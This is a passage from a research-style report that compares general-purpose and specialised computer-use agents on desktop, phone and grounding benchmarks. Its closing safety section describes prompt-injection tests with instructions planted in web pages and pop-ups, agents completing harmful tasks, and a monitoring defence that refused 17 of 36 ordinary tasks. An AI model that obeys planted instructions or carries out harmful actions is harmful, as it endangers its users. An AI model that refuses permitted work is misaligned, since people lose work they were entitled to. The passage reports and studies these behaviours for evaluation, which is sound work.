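| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | All | General | 52.5% |

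Among models with 27 billion parameters, the specialised ones lead Qwen3.6-27B by 24.5 to 27.7 points. They also beat MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6, two open-weight general models many times their size, though Qwen-UI-Agent had a command line and those two did not. Kimi K2.6 uses about as many parameters per token as UI-Mate-27B, so the two differ less in computation than in total size. But Kimi K2.6 needs far more memory, which matters to anyone running it on their own hardware.

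A newer general model may already have removed much of this advantage. *CUA-Master* reports that Qwen3.8-27B performs comparably to CUA-Master-27B on tests that use only the screen. But in the CUA-Lite tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored at most 59.2% on OSWorld, about 20 points below CUA-Master's score. Different harnesses could explain much of that discrepancy, so it is unclear how far behind the general model is.

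Size still matters among specialised models, especially on longer tasks. *UI-Mate* reports that its 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions both scored 91.7% on OSWorld's operating-system tasks, but the larger one scored 11.9 points higher on office tasks and 13.0 points higher on workflows that combine applications.

Few published costs allow a direct comparison of the two families. *cua-speedrun* found that Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best OSWorld score at $0.11 per task, compared with $0.71 for Astra. A general-purpose model can therefore be cheap enough that a small specialised model won't necessarily cost less.

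### Workflows that take people over an hour

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while a typical workflow among the 108 in OSWorld 2.0 takes about 1.6 hours. In one workflow, the agent must file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the correct amount among untidy receipts, and tracing the order through email and a bank's website. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

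Workflows have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI reports the share of workflows in which an agent passes every checkpoint, and keeps the partial score separate.

| Model | Family | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Specialised | 13.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | General | 4.6% | 22.3% |
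| Kimi K2.6 | General | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The figures for Qwen-UI-Agent come from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, published a month after the benchmark. It completed one more workflow than GPT-5.5 but scored 9.5 points lower on partial credit, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure. It did much better than MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 on both measures. Specialised training probably helped, but so did batching and the command line, which accounted for 55.1% of its actions.

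Partial scores have risen quickly since then. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), updated on 3 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. *CUA-Master* reports 36.9% for its specialised 27-billion-parameter model, which is almost certainly a partial score too. On this measure, the three frontier general models lead the small specialised one by 34 to 41 points, a much larger gap than on OSWorld-Verified.

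Yutori's own model, Navigator n2, has a partial score of 65.2%, but the leaderboard doesn't classify it as general or specialised. If it belongs with the specialised models, the gap shrinks to 12.7 points.

The leaderboard gives no full-completion rates for the newer models, and the official leaderboard has not changed since 25 June, so Opus 4.8's 20.6% was still the best official full-completion rate in early September. Fable 5.1 probably has a higher rate, but its partial score doesn't show how much higher.

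XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that the agents failed because they forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and submitted work without checking it. Failures rarely came from trouble with basic control of the screen. The agents spent less than 7% of their steps finding and fixing their own mistakes. Training that mainly improves clicking would do little about these problems. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, which Qwen-UI-Agent had, could do more.

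### Windows, Macs and unfamiliar versions of Linux

Outside OSWorld, frontier and specialised models score closest on WindowsAgentArena. Tencent's researchers report 70.4% for GPT-5.5, 69.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 66.2% for their own UI-Mate-27B. With about 150 tasks, the standard error of the difference between GPT-5.5 and UI-Mate-27B is about 5.4 points, so their 4.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Kimi K2.6 scored 63.3%. ByteDance's specialised UI-TARS-2 scored only 50.6% despite having 230 billion parameters, 11.1 points below the nine-billion-parameter version of UI-Mate.

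Qwen-CUA does much worse on Windows than its OSWorld score would suggest. *CUA-Master* compares it with other models on Windows and on two Mac tests, macOSWorld and MacAgentBench:

| Model | Family | WindowsAgentArena | macOSWorld | MacAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | Specialised | 50.4 | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| CUA-Master-27B | Specialised | 56.2 | 43.0 | 59.9 |
| UI-Mate-27B | Specialised | 63.2 | 37.1 | 45.5 |
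| EvoCUA-1.5-32B | Specialised | 56.0 | 37.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General | 54.4 | 39.2 | 56.6 |

Qwen-CUA matched Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, but scored four points below the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B on Windows. A competitor ran the Windows test, and an unsuitable harness could have lowered Qwen-CUA's score. However, Qwen-CUA had the highest score on MacAgentBench, so a general failure of the set-up seems unlikely.

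On macOSWorld, all five models are within six points of one another, and the general model is in the middle. On MacAgentBench, the four specialised models range from 36.6 to 65.3. Specialisation is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will work on a Mac. The comparison includes no frontier proprietary models, so we can't tell from it whether they also lead on Macs.

Because the "specialised" entries in WindowsWorld are all frameworks, the benchmark is more useful for showing how hard it is to work across applications than for comparing the two families. The best result was 20.44%, from Gemini 3 Flash with screenshots and the accessibility tree. Li and colleagues also compared single-application and multi-application tasks that needed about the same minimum number of actions (10.92 and 11.26 on average). The success rate was 46.15% for single-application tasks and 14.29% for multi-application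 tasks, so the difficulty doesn't come only from length.

Some of the WindowsWorld scores are probably poor measures of the models' ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the 181 tasks from screenshots, although it had scored 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified. Li and colleagues attribute this to trouble with pixel positions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude completed only 0.55% of the tasks when the harness supplied the elements' positions. The shared action format and the limits of 15 to 40 steps may also have lowered its score.

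OSWorld-Pro tests agents on longer tasks and unfamiliar Linux systems. Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order, and 79 of the tasks use versions of Linux or desktop designs that OSWorld doesn't include. GPT-5.6 Sol judges from the full record whether the agent met each subgoal. Its judgments matched human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second human.

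| Model | Weights | All tasks | Unfamiliar systems | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 77.7% | 68.4% | $5.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 74.4% | 74.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 59.0% | 48.1% | $2.81 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Open | 55.1% | 32.9% | $0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 39.3% | 24.1% | $5.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 32.1% | 12.7% | $0.15 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | 28.9% | 10.1% | $1.04 |
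| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 10.2% | 0.0% | $0.16 |

Wang and colleagues tested only general-purpose models. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified but 28.9% in their tests, while Opus 4.8 fell by only about six points. High OSWorld scores therefore fail to carry over for some general-purpose models as well as for GUI-trained ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that scores fell because training data contains mostly Ubuntu with its standard desktop. The harness may also have contributed, especially for Kimi K3, which depends strongly on the action interface.

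Testing Holo3, UI-Mate-27B and Qwen-CUA on OSWorld-Pro would show whether their GUI training taught skills that work on unfamiliar systems. Scores well above Qwen3.8-27B's would mean that it did, while a drop as large as MiniMax M3's would make their OSWorld scores look much less impressive.

### Finding the target

On the grounding test ScreenSpot-Pro, the specialised models have a clear lead until the harness lets each model zoom in on part of the screenshot. These results are from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*:

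| Model | Family | One look | With zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Specialised | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Specialised | 72.9% | 80.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | General | 65.3% | 80.7% |

Zooming added 15.4 points to Seed 2.1 Pro's score and 4.9 to Qwen-UI-Agent's, which reduced the gap between them from 11.3 points to 0.8. Seed's errors apparently came mainly from small details, not from misinterpreting which control the instruction referred to.

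General-purpose models do much better on a newer test. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,500 screenshot-instruction pairs, split equally among spreadsheets, text documents and professional applications. Some targets are much finer than a button, such as the border between two columns or the gap between two letters.

| Model | Group in the test | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional apps |
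|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | Specialist | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% |
| GTA1-32B | Specialist | 65.0% | 29.6% | 70.2% |
| OpenCUA-32B | Specialist | 66.0% | 19.4% | 67.4% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Specialist | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% |

The ranking changes from one subset to another. Opus 5 is first on spreadsheets but third of the three frontier models on professional applications. Among the specialists, OpenCUA-32B is second on spreadsheets, GTA1-32B is second on text, and UI-Venus-2-9B is second on professional applications. A single average would hide these differences from someone choosing a grounding model for spreadsheet work.

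The leading "specialist" is a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-32B, combined with Multi-View Prediction (MVP), a method that has the model locate the target in several altered views of the screenshot and combines the answers. This first-place result is evidence for MVP but provides little evidence about GUI training.

The text scores also overstate the frontier models' lead, because 134 of the 500 text tasks require the model to draw a box around a passage, and specialists that output only a point get zero on them. Without those tasks, Fable 5 would score about 75% and Qwen3-VL with MVP about 46%, narrowing the gap from 35.6 points to about 28.

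The test is also unfair to some general models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% on average because it mostly gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 instead of in pixels. When Sacco and colleagues converted its answers, its score rose to 78.1%, above every specialist. Qwen3.8 Max's score rose from 2.8% to 55.4%. The specialists did not have this problem because each ran with its own prompt and coordinate format.

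The two grounding tests don't contradict each other, because they include different models and the gap is smallest on PointerBench's professional applications, the subset most like ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-Venus-2-9B found at least 89% of ordinary spreadsheet cells and headers, but only 31.6% to 55.8% of borders and resize handles. Specialists seem to have learned targets common in their training, such as buttons and cells, better than thin or unusual ones.

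### Why accurate clicks are not enough

GUI-Owl-1.5-32B and Seed 2.1 Pro scored almost the same on ScreenSpot-Pro with zoom, at 80.3% and 80.7%. On OSWorld-Verified, their developers reported scores of 56.5% and 78.8%. A grounding test like ScreenSpot-Pro gives the model a description of the target, while an agent doing a whole task, as in OSWorld-Verified, must decide what to click next.

A simple calculation shows how much that decision matters. Suppose a task takes 14 steps, about the average for Qwen-CUA on OSWorld-Verified, and one uncorrected error makes it fail. An agent that chooses the right action 95% of the time and hits the target 99% of the time would complete about 42% of such tasks, because (0.95 × 0.99)¹⁴ ≈ 0.42. Perfect clicking would raise this only to 49%. Choosing the right action 99% of the time instead would raise it to 75%.

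A missed click often does no harm if the agent detects that the screen hasn't changed and tries again. Agents differ in how often they need to click, since keyboard shortcuts can replace some clicks. Success also depends on things that can't be measured from a single click, such as remembering a figure from an earlier window or saving the file at the end.

Poor grounding can still hold a model back. Wang and colleagues found that only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks on OSWorld-Pro advanced a subgoal, compared with 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. In one case, MiniMax M3 kept missing the button to close a window. It averaged 21.2 steps per completed subgoal, while Opus 4.8 averaged 6.7. Better grounding would probably raise the success rate of a model like MiniMax M3 a great deal, but most of Opus 4.8's remaining gains would have to come from other improvements.

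## How do phone baselines differ from desktop ones?

Qwen-UI-Agent, a specialised model, leads three of the main phone tests of 2026. Other specialised models score far below general-purpose ones such as Seed 2.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. These results are harder to interpret than the desktop ones because Qwen-UI-Agent's developers helped build two of the three tests, and because phone tests differ so much that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 49.6% on one and 93.8% on another.

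### Touch, one app at a time and closed data

In *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, Wu and Yang (2026) argue against treating web, phone and desktop agents as one category. The settings differ in what the agent can observe, what its actions do, how much depends on hidden state, and the cost and risk of each step. The table compares typical desktop and phone tests.

| | Desktop | Phone |
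|---|---|---|
| Actions | Clicks, right-clicks, drags, typing, keyboard shortcuts | Taps, long presses, swipes, typing, buttons such as "back" and "home" |
| Screen | Several windows, often 1920 by 1080 pixels | Usually one app, for example at 1080 by 1920 pixels |
| Files and commands | Available if the harness offers a command line | Some Android commands, but no access to a commercial app's records |
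| Checking success | Scripts read files and application data | Scripts read app databases on emulators; people or judging models review attempts on live phones |

On a desktop, an agent can usually choose a date by typing it into a field. Phone apps often use a wheel instead, so the agent has to swipe, read the new date and adjust the next swipe. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus tended to swipe the same distance every time and kept overshooting. Wheels, sliders and similar controls caused 9.1% of its failures on live phones.

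Typing can also go wrong without any visible error. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes mobile-use, an Android agent framework from Minitap that reads each field back after typing. In 387 checks, it found 14 texts that differed from what the agent had meant to enter, and the agent corrected only two of them.

Models seem to hit targets more accurately on phones than on desktops, probably because a typical button takes up more of a phone's screen. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave models simple descriptions of targets on several platforms. ByteDance's UI-TARS-72B-DPO located 93.0% of them on Android and 90.8% on iPhones, but 78.6% on Windows and 68.6% on Linux. Phone screens in tests don't necessarily have fewer pixels than desktop screens. Those in *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test built from simulated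 apps, have the same number as a standard desktop screen turned on its side.

When a phone shows only one app at a time, the agent has to remember more. On a desktop, it can keep a receipt open beside a spreadsheet while copying the figures, but on a phone the receipt usually disappears when the agent opens the spreadsheet.

Shortcuts are also scarcer on phones. A harness can send commands to an Android phone through Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers, but these commands can't read the records of a commercial shopping or banking app. A verifier can't read them either to check whether an order went through. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *OS-Omni* by writing 18 apps, including a bank and a ride-hailing service, whose records a script can read. One agent submitted the same transfer twice in the bank app, an error that the final screen might not show.

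### Logins, pop-ups and a judge on live phones

An emulator can start every attempt from the same state. On a live phone, logins expire, pop-ups and human-verification checks interrupt the agent, and content changes. Feng and colleagues show an app whose search suggestions differ between environments, and a shopping cart that is available in one environment but not another. Two models given the same instruction may therefore face different tasks.

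The MAI-UI team reviewed every failed attempt by Qwen 3.7 Plus on two live-phone tests. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives these causes:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Misread the state of the screen | 24.7% |
| Didn't find a function deep inside an app | 19.5% |
| Advertisements, human checks, blank pages and other interruptions | 18.2% |
| Repeated actions that had no effect | 14.3% |
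| Couldn't set a wheel, slider or date picker | 9.1% |
| Lost track of finished work | 6.5% |
| Other | 7.7% |

In a typical misreading, the model mistook the grey hint text in an empty search box for entered text and kept trying to delete it. The team attributes most of these failures to a lack of practice on real phones. This is plausible, but a review of one model's failures can't show that more practice would have prevented them.

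The team scores attempts on live phones with AutoJudge, in which five models independently examine the instruction and every action with its screenshot, then vote for "pass", "failed" or "environment error". Environment errors, such as a lost connection, don't count towards the success rate.

AutoJudge agreed with human reviewers on 618 of 666 attempts, or 92.8%. Its mistakes in the two directions almost cancelled out. With environment errors left out, the judge passed 73.8% of the attempts and the people passed 73.9%. But the judge marked 15 of the 471 attempts that people accepted as failures. At that rate, an agent that never failed would score only about 97%, so the judge can't reliably rank agents near the top of the scale. (When experts reviewed the disagreements, they sided with the judge more often than with the first reviewers, so its true error rate is probably lower.)

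### AndroidControl and AndroidWorld

AndroidControl, the dataset behind the 2024 study of data scale, is a static test. *OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer static test, contains 709 recorded tasks in 29 apps, with the phone's sound and a video clip for each of the 2,579 steps. In 29.8% of the tasks, at least one step depends on something a screenshot doesn't show, such as a spoken instruction or a moment in a video.

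Eight general-purpose models that accept sound and video were tested, and the best got 66.4% of the steps exactly right. Most phone agents receive only screenshots, so they would have to guess at some of these steps.

AndroidWorld, the interactive test with the text-message task, has become too easy to separate the best systems. According to Favreau and colleagues, its public leaderboard on 9 November 2026 listed several systems above the human score of 80% and five at 100%. The systems' developers reported these scores, each from a single trial. AGI-0, one of the five, scored 97.4% in its developer's own report from October 2025.

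Minitap's results are more informative because Favreau and colleagues ran the final version of mobile-use three times on all 116 tasks, with new names, dates and other details each time. Its average success rate was 98.0%. It completed every task at least once, but only 109 (94.0%) in all three runs. Completing a task at least once is a lenient standard, because an agent that succeeded on half its attempts at every task would meet it on 87.5% of tasks in three tries (1 − 0.5³).

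The framework divides the work among five model-based agents that plan, track subgoals, read the screen, decide and act. Favreau and colleagues tested an earlier version on 90 of the tasks to find out which parts mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the decisions, and smaller models handled most of the other roles.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full framework | 79.4% |
| One agent doing all the work, with the other aids kept | 53.3% |
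| One model with every aid removed, including screenshots | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in every role except deciding | 79.4% |
| Full framework, but with Qwen3-VL-8B deciding | 10.0% |

Dividing the work added 26.1 points, but the framework still depended on one strong general-purpose model. A small model could fill all the supporting roles without lowering the score, but the framework was almost useless when the small model made the decisions instead. This resembles the desktop result for GTA1, where a better planner helped more than a better grounding model. The framework also took about twice as long per task as the single model.

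A small specialised model can do about as well alone as the earlier version of mobile-use, which scored 83.2% on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks. MobileRL-9B, the best single model that Favreau and colleagues cite, has nine billion parameters and a reported score of 80.2%.

None of these scores shows that an agent can handle an unfamiliar phone. AndroidWorld varies the details of its tasks but not the kinds of task, and Minitap developed its improvements on other random versions of the same 116 tasks. A few of these improvements are triggered by particular wording in the instruction. On a second benchmark that Minitap had not used during development, its final version beat the earlier one by 7.1 points, a borderline result (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 14.7). In Tran and colleagues' test, every agent did worse when AndroidWorld's tasks were moved to new apps.

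### The two families on MobileWorld and live phones

MobileWorld is harder than AndroidWorld, and its scores still distinguish the leading models. It runs on an emulated Android phone with 20 apps and focuses on long tasks that span several apps. Some tasks require the agent to question the user or call outside tools, so comparisons of GUI agents usually use only the 117 tasks that can be done through the screen alone.

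MobileWorld-Real uses live phones. Its 409 human-written tasks cover 104 apps in China, and nearly half are labeled "hard". The agent may need to ask for missing information or hand the phone to the user. The test leaves out tasks that need a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, because testers can't reliably restore those conditions. AndroidDaily also uses live phones and focuses on common everyday tasks.

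The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives these success rates:

| Model | Family | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | Specialised | 82.1% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | General | 73.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 70.1% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 67.5% | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 35B-A3B | Specialised | 65.0% | 87.4% | 93.9% |
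| Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | 62.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 58.1% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | General | 55.6% | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Specialised | 43.9% | 32.4% | 60.9% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | Specialised | 17.1% | 33.0% | 61.7% |
| PhoneBuddy-4B | Specialised | Not given | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| GELab-Zero-4B | Specialised | Not given | 31.3% | 73.4% |

Apart from the two versions of Qwen-UI-Agent, every general-purpose model beats every specialised one on MobileWorld and MobileWorld-Real. The specialised models are much smaller than Kimi K2.6 and probably smaller than the closed models, so GUI training isn't the only difference.

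GUI-Owl scored 11.5 points lower on live phones than on MobileWorld, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 17.2 points higher. UI-Venus, which is also GUI-trained, scored 15.9 points higher on live phones, so GUI-Owl's drop doesn't show that GUI training works only in emulators. It also doesn't show that live conditions caused GUI-Owl's failures, because the two tests use different tasks and apps.

Qwen-UI-Agent's lead over Opus 4.8 on MobileWorld-Real is about 3.4 standard errors, too large for chance to explain easily. Its 3.5-point lead over Seed 2.1 Pro is only about 1.7 standard errors. Familiarity with the tests may also have helped. The MAI-UI team built MobileWorld-Real, and eight of MobileWorld's first ten authors also worked on Qwen-UI-Agent. The team kept MobileWorld-Real's tasks out of the training data but trained the model on the same set of phones. For emulator training, it rebuilt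 MobileWorld's environment and generated new tasks there.

GELab-Zero's results also suggest that such familiarity matters. It has the lowest score in the table on MobileWorld-Real, but it beats PhoneBuddy, UI-Venus and GUI-Owl on AndroidDaily. At least five people co-authored both AndroidDaily and the GELab-Zero report.

Qwen-UI-Agent also came first on AndroidDaily, which another group designed. This is the best evidence that its strength goes beyond its own team's tests. But the MAI-UI team ran that comparison, and the lead over Seed 2.1 Pro was only 2.3 points, small enough that AutoJudge's errors could decide the order.

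### Simulated apps

AppSim-Bench provides a comparison by researchers outside the MAI-UI team. Feng and colleagues rebuilt parts of 17 popular apps, including WeChat, Amazon and YouTube, and gave them fixed data that testers can reset. Coding agents wrote the first versions, and people tested and corrected them. Scripts check each of the 557 tasks by inspecting the app's final state, the agent's answer or both.

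The simulated apps look realistic. When people compared matching screenshots of real and simulated apps, they couldn't decide which was real in 46.3% of cases and chose the simulation in 19.0% of the rest.

The table gives results for eight of the 19 agents, with a limit of 50 steps. The last two columns group tasks by the number of steps a person needs.

| Agent | Family | All tasks | Up to 5 steps | 11 steps or more |
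|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 50.3% | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 49.7% | 59.2% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 49.6% | 56.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | General | 31.4% | 39.0% | 15.6% |
| MobileAgent-v3.5 | Specialised | 31.4% | 41.5% | 15.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 22.6% | 30.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 17.2% | 26.2% | 1.5% |
| V-Droid | Specialised | 9.9% | 15.3% | 0.7% |

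No agent completed much more than half the tasks, and all 19 failed the same 28.6% of them. Agents that ran out of steps were often stuck, having repeated the same action at least three times in a row in 83% of those attempts.

Feng and colleagues conclude that specialised training doesn't close the gap to the best general-purpose models. That holds for the four specialised agents they tested, one of which, MobileAgent-v3.5, is a multi-agent system. But they didn't test Qwen-UI-Agent. Running it on AppSim-Bench would show whether it still leads on a test that its developers neither built nor ran.

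Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.6% on the simulated apps in AppSim-Bench and 86.2% on the live phones in MobileWorld-Real, even though simulated apps leave out advertisements, slow connections and personal recommendations. The choice of apps may explain part of the gap. MobileWorld-Real uses apps from China, and on AppSim-Bench the model completed 59.4% of the tasks in Chinese apps but 39.4% of those in English ones. The rest could come from harder tasks, a different harness or stricter checking on AppSim-Bench.

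### iPhones

Almost all of this evidence comes from Android. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang et al.) includes iPhone screenshots in its static tests but no live iPhone tasks, because of restrictions in Apple's system.

*OS-Omni*, from November 2026, has 48 live tasks for iOS, the iPhone's operating system. They run on a simulator that requires Apple hardware. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 41.7% of them, while people completed 75.2%. Shen and colleagues didn't test any specialised GUI models, so it remains unknown how well GUI training carries over to iPhones.

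### The same models on desktop and phone

The next table compares seven models on OSWorld-Verified and the two MobileWorld tests, using the scores in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*.

| Model | Family | OSWorld-Verified | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 83.4% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | Specialised | 79.5% | 82.1% | 92.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | General | 78.8% | 73.2% | 88.7% |
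| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 76.2% | 58.1% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | 73.3% | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | General | 73.1% | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Specialised | 56.5% | 43.9% | 32.4% |

These scores don't show whether phones or desktops are harder to operate, because they also depend on how difficult each benchmark's designers made the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 18 points lower on MobileWorld than on desktop, but 10 points higher on MobileWorld-Real. A desktop test of one-click settings would produce high scores even if desktops were hard to operate.

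Phone and desktop tests also have different rules. MobileWorld normally allows 50 steps, while most of the leading OSWorld-Verified results used 100. Qwen-UI-Agent could use a command line on the desktop. A script decides whether a desktop task succeeded, but on live phones five models vote on the result, and environment errors are excluded from the total.

Phone and desktop tests wouldn't be equivalent even with identical step limits. In *OS-Omni*, people needed an average of 45.6 steps and 207 seconds for an Android task (about 4.5 seconds per step), and 89.4 steps and 165 seconds for a Mac task (about 1.8 seconds per step).

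The models' ranking is more informative than the size of their scores. GUI-Owl is last on all three tests, and Kimi K2.6 is second to last. Opus 4.8 leads on the desktop but is third on MobileWorld and fourth on MobileWorld-Real. In this group, desktop results are therefore a better guide to which models are weaker than to which is the best phone agent.

### Does the ranking carry over?

*MMBench-GUI* gave an early indication in July 2025 that rankings change between platforms. GPT-4o with the grounding model UGround came first on Android (47.4%) but fourth of eight on Linux (19.5%). But its Android tasks came from AndroidWorld and its Linux tasks from OSWorld, so the change could be due to the tasks rather than the platforms.

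*OS-Omni* allows a better comparison. One team wrote 48 tasks for each platform and revised them to reduce differences in length. People who had not seen the tasks before did about equally well on every platform. The agents received only screenshots and had up to 300 steps. The table leaves out two small Qwen models that completed no Linux or Android tasks.

| | Linux | Windows | Mac | Android | iPhone |
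|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 72.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 66.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 81.3% | 41.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.8% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
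| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 31.3% | 12.5% |

The three leading models rank in opposite order on Android and Linux. Gemini completed 46 Linux tasks to Opus's 41, but 32 Android tasks to Opus's 39. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but together they amount to a swing of 25 points, about 2.4 standard errors, which is moderately good evidence that the two models have different strengths.

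Spearman's rank correlation measures how well one order predicts another:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the seven models on Linux and Android, the squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/336 ≈ 0.61. The three strongest models outrank the other four on both platforms, but the order within each group changes a lot.

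The action format may explain some of these changes. *OS-Omni* mainly uses short Python commands on desktops and a separate list of touch actions on phones. Qwen 3.8 Max completed 3 of the 48 Linux tasks and 15 of the 48 Android tasks. In Sacco and colleagues' grounding test, the model's score rose sharply once the testers converted its coordinates to pixels. A similar coordinate mismatch could have lowered its desktop results in *OS-Omni*, although it completed three workflows that use desktop actions to control a phone.

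Scores also differ more between operating systems than between desktops and phones. The three leading models average 90% on Linux, 75% on Android, 63% on Windows, 48% on Macs and 31% on iPhones. They did better on Android than on Windows or Macs, and worst on Apple's two systems. One possible cause is that training data contains much more Linux than Mac material, an explanation OSWorld-Pro suggests for lower scores on unfamiliar systems.

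Another 12 *OS-Omni* workflows combine a desktop with an Android phone. For example, the agent may have to edit a file on the phone, move it to the desktop, use it in a document there, and send the results back. Claude Opus 5.5 completed ten, matching the human success rate of 83.3%, while GPT-6 Astra completed seven and Gemini 4 Argon six. The phone appears in a window on the desktop, and the agent controls it with a mouse and keyboard, so these workflows test whether an agent can carry work between devices but not whether it can use touch controls.

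## Do safety tests separate the two families?

Safety tests don't cleanly separate general-purpose agents from specialised ones. When a harmless request leads to harm, recent Claude and GPT models do far better than the specialised models tested alongside them, but open-weight general-purpose models often do about as badly as the specialised ones. When the screen contains misleading text, specialised models sometimes do better than general-purpose ones. Some of these differences reflect caution, but others arise only because an agent failed at the task before it could do any harm.

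### What the tests measure

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of safety test. In a misuse test, the user asks for something harmful and the agent should refuse. In an injection test, the user's request is harmless, but someone has planted instructions in a web page, message or pop-up, and the agent should ignore them. In the third kind, the user's request is harmless, but carrying it out causes harm. For example, a user asks the agent to copy feedback from a text file into a student's essay, but the file contains abuse.

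The desktop benchmark OS-Harm covers all three in its 150 tasks. According to *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the earlier phone benchmark MobileSafetyBench mostly assumes a malicious user.

### Refusal, inability and excessive caution

Suppose agent A attempts 20 of 100 harmful tasks and completes 5, while agent B refuses 80, attempts the other 20 and completes 15. Agent A completes a third as many harmful tasks, but that alone doesn't make it safer. If A leaves the other 80 alone because it can't find the right app, it shows no caution, and a more capable version might complete most of them. If A refuses those 80, the two agents are equally cautious and B is better at the tasks it accepts.

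Counting only harmful actions can make phone agents look safer when they are just less capable. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 risky moments from phone use, with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots cut the average share of unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%, because the share of replies that did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

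An agent can also avoid harm by refusing too many tasks. MirrorGuard, a defence that monitors an agent and rewrites its unsafe reasoning, reduced the specialised EvoCUA-8B's rate of harm on one benchmark from 94.0% to 16.0%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks. A useful safety test therefore has to record refusals and failures separately, and check whether the agent still does harmless work.

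### Misleading screens

*OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of the two families, with 22 open-weight models. It tested them on single screens with persuasive pop-ups, ordinary glitches or planted text, mostly in phone-style tasks. It scored each action as correct, misled or neither, then ranked the models on safety by the share of correct actions minus the share of misled ones.

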